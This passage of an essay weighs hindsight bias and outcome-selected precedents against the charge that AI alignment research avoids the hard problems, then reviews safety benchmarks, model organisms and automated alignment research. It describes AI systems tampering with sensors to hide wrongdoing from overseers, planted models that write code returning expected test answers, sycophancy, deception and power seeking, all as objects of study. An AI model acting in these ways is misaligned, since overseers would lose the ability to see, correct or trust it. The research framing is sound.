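Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning how something turned out, that you could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted as Fischhoff (2003). He gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an event that few of them would know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence saying how the war had ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

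| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions with four different events, which gave 24 such comparisons. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

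The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and students who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome isn't always a mistake, because the outcome is evidence about what was likely. Fischhoff's second experiment avoided this problem by asking a question with a right answer. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points above those of students who hadn't been told. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who had not been told the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated by 8.7 points.

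Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. Both failures looked at symptoms of depression, so they may not be independent. One of them, *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference in its main test and only a small effect when it pooled all the comparisons. Another experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found an average estimate of 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. But people who answered first in hindsight went from 59% to 49% when asked for their foresight, so some people can set an outcome aside. The bias doesn't depend on Fischhoff's design, since Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on it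 from many countries and fields, but its size in any one case is much less certain.

Historians and journalists are exposed to hindsight bias too. Meuer (2022) reports that it appears in written work such as Wikipedia articles. Most people know cases like Vietnam only from accounts written after they ended.

### What people said beforehand

One protection against hindsight is to look for warnings that people gave before the result, and ask what grounds they had. FitzGerald's remark to McNamara is weak evidence of such a warning, because Halberstam published it in 1972, when the war was already going badly. The warnings below are better documented, except for Watson's, which we know from Brenner's recollection.

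| Warning | Grounds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Enthoven, 1967: more troops won't wear the enemy down | Studies of who started the fights | Right for that stage of the war |
| A 1988 review: no sign that heart-rhythm drugs save lives | Deaths in 14 small trials | Right |
| Rajan, 2005: bankers' pay encourages hidden risks | Reasoning about incentives | Right |
| Fleming and DeMets, 1996: viral load may mislead | New drugs might suppress the virus only briefly | Mostly wrong |
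| Fleming and DeMets, 1996: calcium channel blockers may not prevent heart attacks and strokes | No completed trials, and one worrying study of patients' records | Wrong |
| Watson, 1960s: Brenner's worm project is 20 years too early | His judgment of the field | Right about the nervous system, wrong about the project's value |

Fleming and DeMets are the most useful case because they gave sound reasons for doubting several proxies in one article, and some of those proxies turned out to be good. The doubts about blood pressure drugs rested mostly on the fact that nobody had yet checked, which is a good reason to run a trial but a poor basis for predicting its result. Enthoven and the 1988 reviewers, in contrast, had measured something close to the target itself. Rajan is an exception, since he had a plausible mechanism but little data.

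This list probably makes the people who gave warnings look better than it should, because historians record warnings that come true, while false ones usually survive only if somebody tested them.

### Selecting on the outcome

Political scientists call it "selecting on the dependent variable" when researchers choose cases by their outcomes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) showed how this can mislead. Scholars had studied developing countries that grew unusually fast, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and noticed that all of them kept their trade unions weak. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression. Among East Asian countries, the scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across developing countries, including the slow-growing ones, they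 accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Many poor countries had repressed their workers and stayed poor. She pointed out that such a simple test couldn't prove the theory false, but scholars who had looked only at the successes had no grounds for believing it.

A collection of failed proxies has the same gap, because someone who asks for examples of proxies will hear about failures such as body counts. Few people still think of blood pressure as a proxy, and doctors simply treat it. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* calls it a "well-established" marker, along with eye pressure in glaucoma, but is mainly about outcomes that researchers chose badly.

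Direct attacks on hard questions are forgotten too, especially when they fail. We remember a few because of who made them. Einstein spent most of his last 30 years trying to unite gravity and electromagnetism, and failed. He paid little attention to the nuclear forces, which other physicists were then working out. In the 1960s physicists united electromagnetism with one of those forces, using the quantum theory that Einstein distrusted, but gravity has still not been united with the others. Francis Crick, who worked alongside Brenner in Cambridge, moved to California in the 1970s and eventually took on consciousness. In 1990 he and Christof Koch suggested that it depends on nerve cells firing in step about 40 times a second. Koch later bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain by 2023, and that year he conceded. If a less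 famous scientist had spent 30 years on either problem, the resulting papers would probably have gone unread.

These cases don't show that direct attacks are hopeless. Einstein worked directly on gravity for about eight years before completing general relativity in 1915. Convenient substitutes have also failed, in cases that are now forgotten. Delbrück, whose work on phages did so much for genetics, spent much of his later career on a fungus that bends towards light. He hoped it would do the same for the study of the senses, but it didn't.

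To judge whether a field should work on a proxy, we need to know how often proxies succeed and how often direct work on the problem does. Suppose proxies lead to the answer 10% of the time and direct work 2% of the time. A critic could then collect 90 true stories of failed proxies for every ten successes, even though proxies are five times as likely to succeed.

### How much should a resemblance to Vietnam count?

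Suppose a field looks like Vietnam in 1966: the people in charge report steady progress on a number, nobody has checked the number against the target, and a few critics say so. Bayes' rule gives the probability that such a field will fail:

P(fail | looks like Vietnam) = P(looks | fail) × P(fail) / [P(looks | fail) × P(fail) + P(looks | succeed) × P(succeed)]

P(looks | fail) is the share of failing fields that looked like Vietnam at the time, and P(looks | succeed) is the same share among successful fields. Suppose 20 of 100 fields that rely on proxies fail badly, and 18 of those 20 looked like Vietnam. The chance that a field that looks like Vietnam will fail badly then depends on how many of the 80 successful fields also looked like it.

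| Successful fields that looked like Vietnam | All fields that looked like Vietnam | Probability of failure, given the resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| 72 of 80 (90%) | 90 | 20% |
| 48 of 80 (60%) | 66 | 27% |
| 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 | 43% |
| 8 of 80 (10%) | 26 | 69% |

In the first row, resemblance to Vietnam leaves the probability of failure at 20%, where it started, even though nearly every failure resembled Vietnam. A list of failures can show only how common the resemblance was among failures.

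Both biases raise the estimated probability that a field with warning signs will fail. Hindsight makes the warning signs in failed fields seem clearer than they were, which raises the apparent share of failures that had them. Survivorship hides the successes that once looked just as bad, which lowers the apparent share of successes that had them. If 14 of the failures and 48 of the successes really looked like Vietnam, the probability of failure for a field that looks like Vietnam is 14 in 62, or 23%. Someone who remembers 18 such failures and 8 such successes will estimate it at 69%.

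The numbers are invented, and nobody has counted the successful fields that once looked like Vietnam. HIV research may be one, since in the early 1990s it depended heavily on the CD4 count, which was misleading. I would guess that most fields belong somewhere in the middle rows.

### Samples that nobody chose by outcome

Medicine comes closest to having the missing counts. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013) started from every randomised trial that six leading medical journals published in 2005 and 2006, regardless of result. Of the 511 eligible trials, 137 (27%) used a surrogate as their main outcome. The researchers matched these with trials of similar treatments that measured how patients felt, functioned or survived, which left 84 surrogate trials and 101 others to compare.

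Of the surrogate trials, 62% favoured the treatment, compared with 37% of the others. The surrogate trials also found larger effects, with an average odds ratio of 0.51 against 0.76. The odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome among treated patients divided by the odds among untreated patients, where the odds are the number who have a bad outcome divided by the number who don't. If 20 of every 100 untreated patients have a bad outcome, an odds ratio of 0.76 means about 16 of every 100 treated patients do, and 0.51 means about 11. The ratio between the two averages was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.01.

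The gap may have other causes. The surrogate trials were about half the size of the others, and more of them were run at a single centre, which tends to go with larger effects. When the researchers also adjusted for single centres, the ratio fell to 1.28, which chance could explain. The study compared different trials, so it can't show what happened to the patients in the surrogate trials. A surrogate may also respond more strongly because it is closer to the disease.

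Even so, Ciani and colleagues found exaggerated benefits to be common in this sample, but they describe complete failures like the heart-rhythm drugs as "relatively rare". That description isn't based on a count, and failures can stay hidden when nobody runs the later trial. Only 36 of the 84 reports explicitly labeled their outcome a surrogate, so a search for the word would have missed most of them.

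The cohorts of cancer drugs include later results for the same drugs, which Ciani's comparison lacks. Among the accelerated approvals that Naci and colleagues could judge, slightly fewer than half had lengthened life. That is a far worse record than the invented 20% failure rate above, though a drug that doesn't lengthen life is a much milder failure than one that kills. With a starting probability of 50%, the second row of the Bayes table would give 60% instead of 27%, so a good base rate can matter more than the resemblance.

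Hoelzemann and colleagues studied the streetlight effect across 3,864 diseases, most of which nobody would choose as a cautionary tale. In Tangier disease, researchers took 17 years to get from a moderately promising gene to the right one. Across the sample, a moderately promising gene delayed the breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years, when the average wait was about 20 years. The effect was real but much smaller than the famous Tangier case suggests.

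### Mechanisms without frequencies

People who argue from precedents can reply that they never meant to estimate how often such failures happen. An investigator who finds that a crack in the wing brought down an aircraft has learned how cracks spread, even though one crash can't show how many aircraft are cracked. Similarly, the trial of heart-rhythm drugs showed that a drug can improve a biomarker while increasing the risk of death.

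Several claims still hold on this reading. Careful, well-meaning experts can rely on a bad proxy for years. Honest observers can agree and still be measuring the wrong thing, as the hamlet advisers may have done. Rewards can corrupt a count, and the evidence for this is the officers' own testimony, which doesn't depend on how anyone chose the case. The advice to check a proxy also holds, because a check can be worthwhile even when the proxy is unlikely to fail. If there is a 5% chance that a proxy is misleading, the mistake would cost $100, and a check that would catch it costs $2, the check saves $5 on average, which is more than it costs.

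Famous failures can't show how often fields that rely on proxies fail, so they can't show that such fields usually fail or that a particular one probably will.

Even the mechanism is less certain than it looks when the case is extreme. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies in political science, argues that selection bias should worry even researchers who don't care whether their findings generalise. In a disaster on the scale of Vietnam, many things went wrong at once, and a historian can build a convincing story around any of them. Comparing the disaster with a case that ended well helps to show which of them mattered. The choice of comparison also matters. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated different rules for choosing cases and found some far more reliable than others.

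A mechanism is most useful when it tells people what to look for in a new case. Suppose that in 40% of failing fields, but only 5% of successful ones, someone had already measured the target and found that it didn't move with the proxy. Among the 100 invented fields, eight of the 20 failures and four of the 80 successes would show this sign, so a field with it would have a 67% chance of failing. Enthoven's office had evidence of this kind in 1967. Most critics who compare a field to Vietnam point only to a general resemblance.

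## The streetlight charge against alignment research, and the replies

In December 2024 John Wentworth opened a post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, with the joke about the drunk under the streetlight. He said that most AI safety researchers and activists were like the drunk, working on easy problems and neglecting those that could decide whether humanity survives. He cited no other precedent, such as Vietnam or a failed drug. He said the post would "mostly take" the charge "as given" rather than try to convince anyone of it, because answering every researcher's defence would fill hundreds of pages. He linked to earlier arguments and went on to explain how he thought the field got into this state. He could be right about how researchers choose their problems even if the charge is wrong.

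### Why easy problems keep their researchers

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob spends the same time on debate, in which AI systems argue and a human judges. Alice learns how hard her problem is, gets nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob has small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has results, but it is very hard to measure how much they help humanity survive.

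Suppose that each year 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that 80% of the people on hard problems leave, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. The field eventually settles at about 62 people on hard problems and 250 on easy ones, so four-fifths of it works on easy problems even though half the newcomers chose hard ones.

Wentworth acknowledges that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. His view that Bob has made no progress on anything important is a separate judgement, which one researcher called massively overconfident in a reply. The researcher argued that the known objections to both methods concern the worst case and don't rule out an imperfect mixture of techniques, and that people often give up at the first obstacle.

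Wentworth also thinks people flinch from hard problems. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. If a system guarding a vault can feed the cameras a picture of an undisturbed vault, nobody sees the theft, so nobody can learn from it or train the system not to do it again. Carol briefly wonders whether people could manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier problem. She may justify this by saying that the easier version will help a little, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't ask herself whether her work helps, because her friends treat it as useful.

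He says the details of these excuses don't matter for his purposes, since someone who flinches will always find another. But they matter to anyone deciding what to work on, because an excuse can be true. In the invented example of ten teams with a deadline, the best choice for some teams was to start on the tractable problem.

The evidence for flinching is anecdotal. One reader doubted that it happens, because researchers win respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another said that five years earlier people had openly admitted the real problems were too hard for them. A third had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work. A fourth showed that the critics' motives are just as easy to question, with a parody in which a physicist turned alignment researcher dismisses other people's research because engaging with it would mean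 having to understand it.

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through university clubs and wants people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist. Someone familiar with MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates.

### The problem Soares thinks the plans miss

Two and a half years earlier, Nate Soares had gone through other researchers' proposals one by one in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had studied the dangers of advanced AI since long before modern language models. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. Evolution gave people a sex drive that spread their genes well,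 until people became clever enough to invent contraception. In the same way, Soares thinks, training could produce a system that behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find other ways to pursue its goals.

One of Soares's examples is eliciting latent knowledge, Alice's problem, where researchers hope to train one part of a system to report the knowledge held in the rest. He thinks this reporter is likely to stop working just as the system becomes much more capable. He also objects that a training scheme by the researcher Vivek Hebbar assumes the system gains all its abilities in training, where people can check each step. People get much of their ability from culture and textbooks rather than their genes, and Soares expects an advanced AI system to gain much of its ability outside training too.

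Wentworth sees the central problem as feedback that an AI system can falsify, and Soares sees it as good behaviour that doesn't survive a jump in ability. In both cases, researchers could watch their methods succeed on every system they can safely test and still be wrong about the one that matters. Soares's previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*, names learning how to aim a powerful AI system at anything at all as a central obstacle. He writes there that a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody is working on the central parts of the problem, and he denies that he is pessimistic because the problem is extraordinarily difficult technically.

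A researcher working on eliciting latent knowledge replied that the work wasn't meant to solve the sharp left turn. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center ran that work, found Soares's arguments too vague to engage with. He prefers to take the hardest difficulty that researchers can state concretely, try to solve it, and learn from where the attempt gets stuck. Wentworth objected that this fails automatically if stating the problem faithfully is the hard part. Christiano answered that he was asking for examples of the difficulty and of the approaches that fail because of it, not a formal statement, and that he didn't yet see the sharp left turn emerging from such examples.

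Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, said he ignored the sharp left turn because he thought it unlikely, not because he thought it would be hopeless. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. On both their views, a researcher who neglects the sharp left turn may be looking where the problems are likely to be.

Critics of prosaic alignment don't agree on the hard parts either. Soares included Wentworth among the people whose plans fell short, crediting him with one idea that might address the real problem but describing him as mostly working on something else. Wentworth replied that this description was wrong and that he worked on problems that many different strategies would have to solve.

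A reader of Wentworth's post saw a further risk in this disagreement. Theorists' lists of core problems all differ, and Christiano once listed 27 points on which he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. If most such lists are wrong, people who stick to their own may spend years on an irrelevant problem. The reader guessed that this had done about as much damage as streetlighting, and pointed to the many research plans from 2018 that had made little progress since.

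### The language-model analogy

The most direct reply to Wentworth came from a reader who mostly agreed that prosaic work was streetlighting but thought he went too far in condemning the whole field. The reader recalled that language and vision researchers once insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns and that making them larger was no progress towards real understanding. Few people now deny that making them larger was considerable progress. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could write a plausible news story about unicorns in the Andes, and nobody could tell whether this was a step towards general intelligence or an amusement. Alignment research that looks shallow today might also turn out to be progress.

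Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor and that progress on a hard problem doesn't always look like a direct attack on it. He complained that in alignment the poor work is also the most influential. The reader answered that this had been true of language models too. Academics looked down on scaling because it wasn't novel, and an early paper measuring how performance improves with size went almost unnoticed.

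Wentworth also proposed testing whether the work will still be relevant once someone has solved the rest of the problem and several other things have changed unpredictably. He thinks prosaic alignment fails this test. The test is good, but people have to apply it before they know what the solution looks like, which is Steel's extrapolator's circle again. In 2019, for example, a reasonable person could have concluded that work on GPT-2 failed the test.

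Citing language models as a precedent picks out a famous success and leaves out the failures. Other approaches to AI that critics called shallow, such as the hand-written rule systems of the 1980s, did turn out to be dead ends, and the analogy gives no reason to think that alignment research is more like language models than like those approaches. Researchers scaling up language models could also track the model's error in predicting the next word, which fell smoothly as the models grew, so they soon knew whether scaling was improving prediction. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure of whether a method will control a system that can deceive the people measuring it.

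The reader suggested that interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is computing from its internals, might keep its value. Wentworth agreed and said he didn't usually count it as prosaic alignment. He said the field would plausibly be on track to solve the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have. This charge is much milder than the one in *The Field of AI Alignment*, because Wentworth concedes that some researchers are looking in a sensible place but says they will be too late.

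### Theory that never meets a test

Other readers criticised the theoretical work that Wentworth favours. One called it a castle in the clouds and thought the field's worst mistake had been waiting so long to experiment on real systems. In this reader's view, the early arguments about dangerous AI relied on loose analogies with evolution and on assumptions, such as unlimited computing power, that don't fit neural networks. Another quoted Conor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, as saying that "good philosophy has to have feedback loops with reality" or people get confused.

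A defender of the theorists replied that every technical field studies idealised cases, including machine learning, whose best-known theorem on what neural networks can represent sets no limit on their size. He also asked the critic for grounded predictions about a superintelligent system. The critic predicted, among other things, that its behaviour would be a collection of rules of thumb and that it wouldn't draw one sharp line between itself and the world. The defender was unimpressed because he wanted to know whether the system would resist control or seize resources.

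Both objections are fair. Experiments on current systems give quick answers to questions that may not be the important ones, while theorists work on the important questions but have no way to find out when they have gone wrong. In a separate exchange about funding, Wentworth argued that the problems that might kill people are exactly those with bad feedback, because problems that everyone can see coming don't need much research to stop. That is probably right for an AI system that hides its intentions, but other disasters have had visible precursors, as in Vietnam, where Enthoven's analysts could see that the enemy was choosing its fights.

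### The war on cancer

That exchange contains the most explicit use of history in this dispute. Someone asked Wentworth why campaigners didn't seek public money for alignment, and he said he would prefer no funding at all. The other person replied that cancer research is inefficient but still achieves a great deal. Wentworth answered with a scenario in which politicians declare war on cancer and fund research heavily without understanding the science. Weak projects flood the field, and the people behind them start deciding what counts as success. He pointed to a chart showing that cancer drugs pass clinical trials less often than other drugs, and thought it plausible that cutting cancer funding to a tenth would raise the pass rate to normal and leave the benefits about the same.

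Between 2006 and 2015, about 5% of the cancer drugs that entered human trials in the United States reached the market, compared with about 12% of other drugs. But the rest of the argument doesn't follow from this low pass rate. If 1,000 cancer drugs enter trials and 5% pass, patients get 50 new drugs, while if 100 enter and 12% pass, they get 12. The benefits would be the same only if the other 38 drugs were worthless.

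Many of them might be, since a few drugs brought most of the benefit of the early approvals that Naci and colleagues studied. But funders would have to know which projects to keep. If they cut nine projects in ten at random, they would expect to lose nine-tenths of the benefit, and the pass rate wouldn't change.

The record since the National Cancer Act of 1971 is mixed. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer rose for another 20 years and has since fallen by about a third. Much of the fall came from people giving up smoking, so research spending doesn't fully explain it. Some of the research proved useful elsewhere. The National Cancer Institute spent heavily in the 1960s and 1970s searching for viruses that cause human cancer and found few. But scientists in that field learned to detect retroviruses and to grow the blood cells they infect, and these methods helped identify HIV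 as the cause of AIDS by 1984.

Wentworth himself pointed out the main difference between cancer research and alignment research. Clinical trials eventually show whether a cancer treatment works, so some good ideas survive among many bad ones, but alignment researchers have no such test. The approvals based on tumour shrinkage support his worry better than the pass rates do, because they suggest that even a field with a good test may avoid using it.

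Wentworth's opponents also cited precedents. One credited France's success in pure mathematics partly to its many permanent, publicly funded posts, and another pointed out that machine learning is large, publicly funded and productive. A third reader replied to the first that mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas an alignment paper can contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. Machine learning also has quick tests. Wentworth conceded that he was unsure whether a large injection of public money would do good or harm, leaving aside the risk of speeding up AI. He was much more confident that it would achieve less than a tenth of what one would expect from the amount spent.

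### Steam engines on both sides

Another reply to Wentworth reproduced a 2017 post by Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. LeCun was answering a colleague who had compared machine learning to alchemy, and he argued that engineers usually build things before anyone has a theory of how they work. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the theory of flight.

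*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, by a critic on the other side, also uses an analogy to steam power. It describes Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 after others had spent decades improving steam pumps. He left out the brakes, which a pump never needs, and allegedly crashed the vehicle into a wall. In the essay's thought experiment, the reader must build such a vehicle in 1765 and will die if they get it wrong.

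Cugnot's story illustrates well a problem that no amount of work on the easier machine would have revealed. It doesn't show that such a problem has to be fatal; the essay adds that condition. The real vehicle moved at walking pace, and a crash would have taught its builder to fit brakes. Engineers learned to make boilers safe partly by investigating explosions that killed people. LeCun's examples have the same limitation, because the builder of a bad telescope could look through it and try again. Both precedents leave open whether people will survive their first serious mistake with a very capable AI system and recognise it as a mistake.

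Soares's comparison with evolution is also a precedent, and the only one in the dispute from biology. One reader thought it was the wrong one, because evolution shaped how people learn rather than choosing their goals directly, and training an AI system more closely resembles a child learning values from experience. Each comparison rests on a single species, so we can't tell from either how often training produces goals that its designers didn't want.

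### Later versions of the charge

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Soares and Yudkowsky, 2025) argues against building superintelligent AI with present methods. One reader summarised part of its case as the claim that nobody has an alignment plan that works even on paper. This goes further than the streetlight charge, which faults most researchers for choosing the wrong problems.

*What just happened?*, an essay that cites figures from 2025, argues that prosaic alignment research helped build the technology it was meant to make safe, whereas the drunk in the joke loses only time. Its author joined OpenAI in 2021. Researchers trained language models on people's ratings of their answers, partly in the name of alignment. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of one more than 100 times larger. The author sees little difference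 between these projects and what someone trying only to advance AI would have done. Christiano has defended the work, saying that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead.

The author doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and says events have borne out Christiano's bet that researchers could reach very capable AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. But the author agrees with Yudkowsky that Christiano's best-known proposal, which combines many copies of a safe, limited AI system into a more capable one, hides the hard part in how the copies interact.

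The essay also questions whether researchers must choose between studying present systems and understanding intelligence. Even if companies build very capable AI without understanding it, researchers could still use a theory of intelligence to make it safe. Wentworth's own research similarly aims for claims about how AI systems represent the world that he can test on many existing systems and prove will hold for new kinds. Some theorists are less dismissive of prosaic work than he is. One considers mathematical research neglected and possibly crucial, but accepts that it may come too late while prosaic methods succeed, and that any success it has will come through working with ordinary systems.

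## How alignment research compares with the historical cases

Alignment researchers can check some of their work within an hour and some of it hardly at all. In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could do this research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts it by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, progress means a better score, such as a lower rate of lying on a standard test. In normal science, researchers argue about what their experiments mean, but further experiments settle many of the arguments. Conceptual research deals with questions such as which threats matter, or whether all the evidence for a system's safety adds up. People can only think and argue about these, with no experiment or proof to settle them. Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of judging normal science but a weak one of judging conceptual research.

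Much current alignment work is of the first two kinds, which is an advantage. But whether a result will hold for a far more capable system is a conceptual question, so even this easier work depends on a harder kind of judgement. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic. He thinks people could probably build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, and that those systems could then help with the rest.

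### Safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's responses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They found that 170 (81%) test only for dangers that people have already described, and two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. For 79%, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, which can count an insult and a recipe for poison equally. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

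As a first step towards linking scores to real use, they suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in a large collection of real conversations. The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

| Kind of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Answered per 100,000 real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
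| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones but would answer about six times as many sexual requests. (The last column is calculated from the other two. Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, which don't fit their own formula.) This is still far from measuring harm, because nobody has counted what people did with the answers.

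Two audits tested whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. The benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) include R-Judge, in which a model labels records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the models tested. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined data from HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into a single score. Even a dataset meant to measure only refusal of harmful requests measured several things, which together predicted a model's other answers far better than any single dimension did. According to the second audit, one score can still rank models well enough for some purposes.

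It is also encouraging that models that did well on AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, tended to resist attempts to trick them into misbehaving. The correlation was 0.72 after controlling for general knowledge, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. But the two tests partly measure the same thing, so some agreement is expected, just as a hamlet adviser and a student interviewer who had both asked the same chief would tend to agree.

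Benchmarks in general have similar problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites one in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separated the best models well. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Judging a method on requirements it never saw

One remedy is to judge a training method on proxies it wasn't trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Human drivers roll through stop signs. Hazards are also so rare that a car could improve its average score by imitating routine driving better, even if it handled hazards worse.

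They propose writing down many separate requirements, each with its own situations, its own measure of error and a threshold for an acceptable error. The aim is to make this probability as small as possible:

P(average error on a requirement > that requirement's threshold), for a requirement drawn at random

The system gets no extra credit for exceeding a requirement's threshold, so smooth driving on an empty road can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. Developers train the system on some of the requirements and test it on others.

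Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is enough to measure the gap between old and new requirements to within an error of ε, with at most a probability δ of missing by more. Testing 8 × ln(4/δ) / ε² new requirements, with 1/ε examples of each, is sufficient. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that means 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples, including those used to run the same test on the old requirements. Fewer might be enough, but a typical alignment study tests its methods on a handful of benchmarks.

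The calculation assumes that someone can draw new requirements at random from everything people want. But people can write down only the requirements they have thought of, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing requirements that capture our intentions remains an open problem. Withholding requirements is a good defence against a method that games particular tests. People came to trust viral load in a similar way, because it predicted patients' health across different kinds of drug, but researchers could also count deaths.

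### Models with planted flaws

Ideally, researchers would study a model that developed a dangerous flaw by itself. But *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that with such a model they often don't know the true answer and can't hold everything else constant. So they plant the flaw and call the result a model organism of misalignment. One model in that paper learned five ways of cheating, including writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. Another learned to agree with users through examples in which the users were always right, and the researchers then checked whether it would also agree with users who were wrong.

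A researcher who plants a flaw can check whether a method finds it, just as researchers could check the liver chip's results using drugs whose effects on people doctors already knew.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on how the flaw was planted. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways. Six added it after the model's ordinary training, which is the usual practice. The seventh worked it into the ordinary training, which is probably closer to how a real flaw would arise. They adjusted the training so that nearly every version showed its quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the seventh.

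They then tried four interpretability methods on the 61 resulting models. In most comparisons, a method found the same quirk far more easily in some versions than in others, and the easiest versions differed by quirk, method and underlying model. The quirk was often harder to find in the more realistic seventh version. It was usually harder still in another 96 models that had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that had it. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that their results "cast substantial doubt" on using such models to judge interpretability methods.

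If almost any method finds a flaw that researchers planted in the usual way, a method's success is only weak evidence that it would find a real flaw. The diabetic mice had the same problem, since more than a hundred treatments protected them. But the alignment researchers learned of the weakness from an experiment on small models, while the diabetes and ALS researchers learned of theirs after trials in patients. Others are already working on better substitutes, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes judging models with planted flaws on several criteria, including whether their internal activity and written reasoning look natural.

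This work does not yet have an equivalent of the yeast experiment, in which a human gene worked in another species. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closest. It compares three published models that misbehaved widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. Training had shifted the models' internals in nearly the same direction. An index of how much the shifts had in common was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. Training on bad financial advice also made a model worse on medical questions, and training on bad medical advice had a weaker effect on financial questions.

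Finding the same shift in three models is like finding the same gene in three kinds of yeast. But researchers made all three models in much the same way, which may explain the shift. A closer equivalent of the yeast experiment would start with a flaw that arose during a commercial model's ordinary training and that developers later confirmed by other means. Researchers could then test whether methods developed on planted flaws would have found it.

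### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported that AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. Two of the three work with or for Anthropic, whose models they used as researchers. Nobody had planted the flaws, which small, publicly available models already had. They were:

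- giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy)
- obeying a disguised harmful request (a jailbreak)
- obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- violating privacy
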